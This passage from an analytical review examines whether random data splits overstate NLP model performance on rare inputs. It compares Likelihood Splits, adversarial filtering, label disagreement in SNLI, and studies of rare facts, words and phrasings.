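Godbole and Jia point out that adversarial filtering lowers human accuracy more than Likelihood Splits do. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues repeatedly trained simple classifiers on parts of SNLI and deleted the examples that these classifiers most reliably got right. On the hardest version, human accuracy fell from 88.1% to 77.8%, while RoBERTa's fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. The human loss was about a third of RoBERTa's, whereas on the fine-tuned split it was three-fifths of ELECTRA-large's. A Likelihood Split contains fewer examples that people get wrong, but these may explain a larger share of the models' loss.

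The filtering also did much more to remove shortcuts than the fine-tuned Likelihood Split did. It lowered the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that sees only the hypothesis by 23.5 points, from 72.0% to 48.5%, while the split lowered it by 5.6 points.

The human check also covers only the best-labelled part of the data. Bowman and colleagues collected extra labels for all of the original development and test pairs, but for few of the training pairs. A Likelihood Split pools all these pairs before dividing them again, so most of its test pairs have only their writer's label. Among the pairs with five labels, the majority label differed from the writer's in 6.8%. If the head of SNLI had that many doubtful labels, ELECTRA-large could hardly score 96.7% on it. Doubtful labels are therefore probably rarer in the head than elsewhere, though this doesn't show how many are in the tail.

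Five labels aren't always enough either. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI pairs where only three of the original five annotators agreed. The majority label changed for 25% of them. For example, under the original label, a woman wearing headphones on a bench is definitely listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Across these pairs and similar ones from another dataset, model accuracy fell from about 90% where people mostly agreed to about 50% where they agreed least. If the tail had even modestly more disputed pairs than the rest of the data, every model would be less accurate there.

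Annotators can disagree without making a mistake, since some sentences have two reasonable readings. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) separated errors from reasonable disagreement by asking annotators to explain their labels and then judge whether each explanation made sense. Doing this for a few hundred held-out SNLI pairs would estimate the label errors much better than human accuracy does.

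### Could a model have learned the answer?

Even if a model fails only because it hasn't trained on the tail, the problem may be in the training data rather than the model. Geiger and colleagues show this with a small logical language. To learn what "if A then B" means, a learner needs its truth value for all four combinations of true and false for A and B. If the training data leave one out, the learner can only guess. They call training data fair if a simple learner that memorizes what each operation does with each possible input would learn the complete rule.

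Godbole and Jia's rule against unseen SQL atoms has no counterpart for English words or facts about the world, which nobody can check in the same way. SNLI's training examples may never explain what crowdsurfing is, or that Lincoln Logs are a toy. A pretrained model could have learned these things elsewhere, so testing them isn't pointless. But a mistake on such an example might only show that the model never came across the word, not that it is bad at generalizing from what it has learned.

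## Do random splits overstate performance on rare inputs?

The question combines two claims. One is that the average score on a random split hides lower accuracy on rare inputs. The other is that a random split overestimates how well a system will do on new data in general.

Godbole and Jia's results support the first claim. Their models were less accurate on every Likelihood Split than on random splits, and on SPIDER and SNLI they were more accurate on the head than on a random test set. The random-split average therefore combines higher accuracy on the head with lower accuracy on the tail, but we can't tell why the tail is weaker because the control is missing.

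The second claim needs test data from outside the dataset, and Godbole and Jia have none. A random split gives a fair estimate for new inputs that come from the same source in the same proportions, rare ones included. Suppose a tenth of the dataset is tail. The imaginary system from earlier, with 95% accuracy on the head and 50% on the tail, will score 90.5% on a random test set and on new inputs with the same share of tail, but only 81.5% if three-tenths of the new inputs are tail. Whether a random split misleads therefore depends on how the new inputs differ from the old ones, which re-dividing a dataset can't show.

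### Tests on new data

The dispute began over whether a single fixed split could rank systems reliably. For years, researchers had compared part-of-speech taggers, programs that label each word as a noun, verb and so on, using one fixed split of a set of Wall Street Journal articles. In 2019, Gorman and Bedrick re-tested eight taggers on that split and on many random ones. The rankings differed noticeably, and they recommended random splits.

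Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits also overstate performance. For seven tasks, they compared the scores from several kinds of split with the score on new data that users would expect the system to handle. For example, they trained a tagger on the Wall Street Journal and tested it on articles from Xinhua, and they tested a model trained on tweets with tweets from the following day. One of their harder splits holds out the longest sentences. Another, which they call adversarial, picks an example at random and holds out its nearest neighbours, so that the test set is a cluster unlike the rest of the data.

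For most tasks, the score is the share of a guessing baseline's errors that the model avoids, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. For headlines, the baseline copies the input sentence. For translation quality, the score is the typical size of the error, so lower is better.

| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part-of-speech tagging | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
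| Word classification | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Spotting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | -0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |
| Rating translation quality (error) | 0.626 | 0.621 | 0.711 | 0.767 |

Random splits overstated performance on new data for all seven tasks. The mean squared difference from the result on new data was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits. Length splits still overstated performance on five tasks, and adversarial splits on four. Søgaard and colleagues would prefer several independent test sets, and recommend biased splits only where those aren't feasible.

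These averages depend heavily on two tasks, word classification and spotting swapped words, which account for almost nine-tenths of the random splits' squared error. In both tasks, the training sentences came from one collection of books and the new sentences from another, the Gutenberg corpus, which probably has many more old books. On the other five tasks, the mean squared difference is about 0.005 for random splits, 0.009 for length splits and 0.004 for adversarial ones, so holding out long sentences gave a worse estimate than dividing at random.

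The results also don't isolate the effect of rarity. Articles from another newspaper differ from the training data in topic and style, and Søgaard and colleagues don't score the rare sentences among them separately.

They also found a case where the system that scored higher on random splits scored lower on the new articles. Removing the tagger's last layer, which scores whole sequences of tags, lowered the tagger's score on random splits from 0.962 to 0.952 but raised it on the new articles from 0.927 to 0.930. In Godbole and Jia's tests, by contrast, the ranking of systems hardly changed between splits.

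Liu and Dorr (2024), in *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, favoured random splits. They tested four models on cutting words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. They first set aside 10% to 50% of each language's words to stand in for new data. Then they divided the remaining words into training and evaluation sets, either at random or adversarially.

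When they chose the new words at random, every model's average score under random splits matched its average score on the new words to two decimal places. The best model scored 0.80 on both the evaluation set and the new words. The score is F1, which balances the share of the model's cuts that are correct with the share of correct cuts that it finds. With adversarial splits, the same model scored 0.76 on the evaluation set and 0.79 on the new words, so these splits slightly underestimated performance. The design almost guarantees the match under random splits, since the evaluation set and the new words are both random samples of the same list.

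The result changed when Liu and Dorr chose the new words adversarially. Random splits then overestimated scores on the new words by 0.15 on average, and adversarial splits by 0.09. The best model scored 0.80 on a random split but 0.65 on the new words.

Models trained on random splits still did better on the new words than those trained on adversarial splits (0.65 against 0.59 for the best model), probably because an adversarial split keeps a whole region of the data out of training. Random splits also predicted the ranking of the models slightly more often, in 78.7% of cases against 75.8%, or 91.5% against 90.3% when the new words were chosen randomly. However, all the new words came from the same datasets as the old ones, so Liu and Dorr didn't test a new source or a later period. They don't extend their conclusion to other tasks.

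The two studies disagree less than it seems. In both, random splits overstated performance when the new data differed from the old. Liu and Dorr also tested new data that didn't differ, and there random splits gave accurate estimates. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, reviewed 257 papers and concluded that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the evaluation. That is a softer position than Søgaard took in 2020, and it seems correct. A random split suits someone who wants to know how a system will do on more data of the same kind. A Likelihood Split is better for finding where the system fails, but accuracy on it doesn't predict accuracy in use, because no real group of users sends only unlikely utterances.

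### Splits based on a model's internal representations

Züfle and colleagues cite Godbole and Jia as an example of using a model to determine what is difficult, but they split hate-speech data by a model's internal representations instead of likelihood. In the harder version of their method, they hold out groups of posts that are close to each other and far from the rest. On Reddit posts, the F1 score for hateful posts fell from about 82% to mostly between 0 and 25%, a much larger drop than on any Likelihood Split.

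They also ran a check that Godbole and Jia didn't. Before splitting their other dataset, which comes from Twitter and Gab, they set aside a random tenth of it. Models trained on the hard split did about as well on this tenth as models trained on a random split, so the hard split's training data was good enough for learning the task in general.

Rarity doesn't explain these failures well. On the Twitter and Gab posts, the drop was larger when the test set contained more rare words (a correlation of 0.44) and smaller when it shared more words with the training set (-0.51). On Reddit, neither correlation was significant. In one split that Züfle and colleagues plotted, the held-out posts lay between the hateful and the harmless ones, so they may be borderline cases that are hard regardless of the training data.

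### What changes when models are prompted

The models in these comparisons learned their task from the training part of a dataset. People who use a large language model today usually skip this step and describe the task in a prompt, in which case the training part of a Likelihood Split has no function. Moving an example from one part to the other doesn't change what the model has seen, because that depends on its pretraining data. The pretraining data may also include the dataset. Dhar and colleagues point out that when developers don't disclose this data, researchers have difficulty telling memorization from generalization.

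Rarity also means something different for a prompted model, because it depends on how often similar text occurred in pretraining, which outsiders can usually only estimate. A Likelihood Split can still pick out questions that such a model tends to get wrong, but it no longer tests whether the model can generalize from the head to the tail.

The high scores mentioned earlier on the original datasets, 91.2% on SPIDER for an agent built on o1-preview and 93.1% on SNLI for RoBERTa-large, are also averages, so they could hide low accuracy on rare inputs. Godbole and Jia held out 26% of SPIDER as the tail. If the tail is that large and contains all of the agent's errors, the agent's accuracy on it would be only 66%. For SNLI they held out 3.5%. RoBERTa-large got 6.9% of the examples wrong, so if the tail is that small, the model's accuracy on it could be anything, even zero. The true accuracies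 are surely higher than these minimums, but finding out how much higher would require a separate score for the tail.

### Rare facts

*In Search of the Long-Tail* (2023) adopts Godbole and Jia's definition of the tail as text to which a language model assigns low likelihood, but applies it to knowledge. Its dataset, LINT, contains 108,000 short inferences, half common and half rare. A common one is that an organization with a branch in the Great Lakes Region has an office in North America. A rare one is that an organization with a branch in the Tarapacá Region has an office in South America.

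The researchers generated these statements instead of re-dividing existing ones. They wrote 417 rules with blanks and had a language model suggest values for one blank at a time. A second model filtered out wrong values, and a third ranked the rest by likelihood. The researchers then kept the least likely values, or the most likely ones for the common half. Asking GPT-4 for less frequent terms didn't work, because its statements were on average no less likely than before.

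GPT-4 judged 23.6% of the common statements correctly and 18.7% of the rare ones, a relative drop of 21%. Its scores are low partly because a statement counted only if the model correctly answered 13 differently worded questions about it. Godbole and Jia measure the drop by how much the error rate grows, which is only 6.5% here because GPT-4 already got most of the common statements wrong. People scored 83.1% on the common statements and 82.4% on the rare ones, which suggests that the rare statements aren't harder to verify or more often mislabeled. It doesn't show that people knew the rare facts equally well, because they were told to use search engines.

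Hupkes and Bogoychev (2025), in *MultiLoKo*, split questions by page visits instead of likelihood. They collected questions in 31 languages about popular Wikipedia pages, then put those about more visited pages in the development set and those about less visited pages in the test set. Eleven models averaged 24% on the development set and 21% on the test set. The difference is small, but even the rarer topics come from the 6,000 most visited pages in each language, so the test set doesn't cover very rare topics.

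Hupkes and Bogoychev had doubted that the split would matter, because a rarely visited page is as likely to be in the pretraining data as a popular one. They suggest that models may learn these facts mainly from sources other than Wikipedia.

Neither result bears directly on Godbole and Jia's claim, which is about processing rare sentences and not about remembering rare facts.

### Rare words

Outsiders can't count how often a word occurred in the training data of most large models. *LongTail-Swap* (Algayres, Saint-James and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by testing 16 small models trained on known texts of either 10 million or 100 million words. In one test, a model has to rate a sentence about a cat sleeping on a mat as more likely than the same sentence with "boat" in place of "cat". A model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

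Averaged over three such tests, accuracy was about 21 points lower on rare words than on frequent ones for the models trained on the smaller text, and about 16 points lower for those trained on the larger text. The test of word meaning had the largest gaps, 32 and 29 points. The models trained on the larger text did better even on words that occurred equally often in both texts, so accuracy depends on more than how many times a word occurs.

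Rare words do much less harm to larger models, at least in grammar. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested seven models with up to 72 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, covering 67 constructions. They filled the same constructions with common words and with words that occur at most about once in six million. The rare words made the sentences much less likely under every model, but accuracy fell by only 0.6 to 2.6 points. A sentence's difficulty therefore depends on whether the task requires knowing the unusual words, not on low likelihood alone.

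Some constructions require a model to know the particular words involved. For example, it has to know that "laud" takes an object and "toil" does not to see that "All fitters are lauded by most laymen" is grammatical and "All fitters are toiled by most laymen" is not. Accuracy fell by 14 points on one set of passives like this, but rose by 9 points on one type of subject-verb agreement where the word endings reveal the answer.

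Part of the loss comes from unclear sentences. White and Arase asked three native speakers to judge a sample of the pairs. In the constructions where models got worse, the speakers' share of correct choices fell from 97.7% to 87.7%, and they couldn't decide on about a third of the rare pairs. When White and Arase asked the models directly whether each sentence was acceptable, accuracy on these pairs fell by 6.7 points. Keeping only the pairs that at least two speakers judged as intended reduced the drop to 4.2 points.

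In an earlier version of *Large Language Models Are Robust to Low-Frequency Words in Grammatical Evaluation*, from March 2026, White and Arase swapped new words into existing sentences. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 79.7% to 72.5% when the new words were common, and to 70.8% when they were very rare. Putting ordinary words into odd combinations therefore lowered the score about four times as much as making the words rare. The held-out sets in Likelihood Splits will contain both odd combinations and rare words, because GPT-2 presumably gives low likelihoods to both.

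The two versions differ on which constructions are most affected. In the March version, the largest loss was in agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books"), but in the later version agreement mostly held steady. The evidence for a small average effect is therefore stronger than the evidence about which constructions are most affected.

### Rare answers and rare phrasings

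An ordinary question can have an answer that is improbable as text. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues found that OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, still did better when the right answer was more probable text, though much stronger models have since replaced o1. A Likelihood Split of SPIDER ranks examples by the likelihood of the question, not of the SQL answer, so it doesn't directly select for improbable answers.

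Rare wordings of ordinary questions are closer to what Godbole and Jia had in mind. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini rewrite school maths problems ten times in more common words and ten times in less common ones. For each problem, they kept the version with the most frequent words and the version with the least frequent, provided three annotators agreed that both meant the same as the original. This left 738 problems. They did the same with commonsense questions. Both versions of a question have the same answer, so the comparison holds the underlying problem fixed, which a Likelihood Split can't do. The table gives the accuracy of three prompted models in percent.

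| Model | Maths, common wording | Maths, rare wording | Commonsense, common wording | Commonsense, rare wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.7 | 60.7 | 69.7 | 67.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.5 | 63.6 | 72.4 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.8 | 80.5 | 77.0 | 75.3 |

Rare wording lowers accuracy on the maths problems by about 8 points, which raises the error rate by 26% to 73%. It lowers accuracy on the commonsense questions by about 2 points.

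Lu and colleagues also had models translate sentences from English into 100 languages. For 99 of the languages, DeepSeek-V3's translations overlapped more with a reference translation when the English wording was common than when it was rare. This is weaker evidence, because the reference is a translation of the original sentence, and the common version may be closer to the original than the rare one is.

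The rare versions of the maths problems are also harder to read. GPT-4o-mini was told to use words that were "less common, more complex", and the rare versions score two school grades above the common ones on a standard readability formula. This complexity may account for some of the 8-point gap. Still, this study gives the most direct evidence of any here that rare wording lowers accuracy even when the problem stays the same. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less sensitive to wording.
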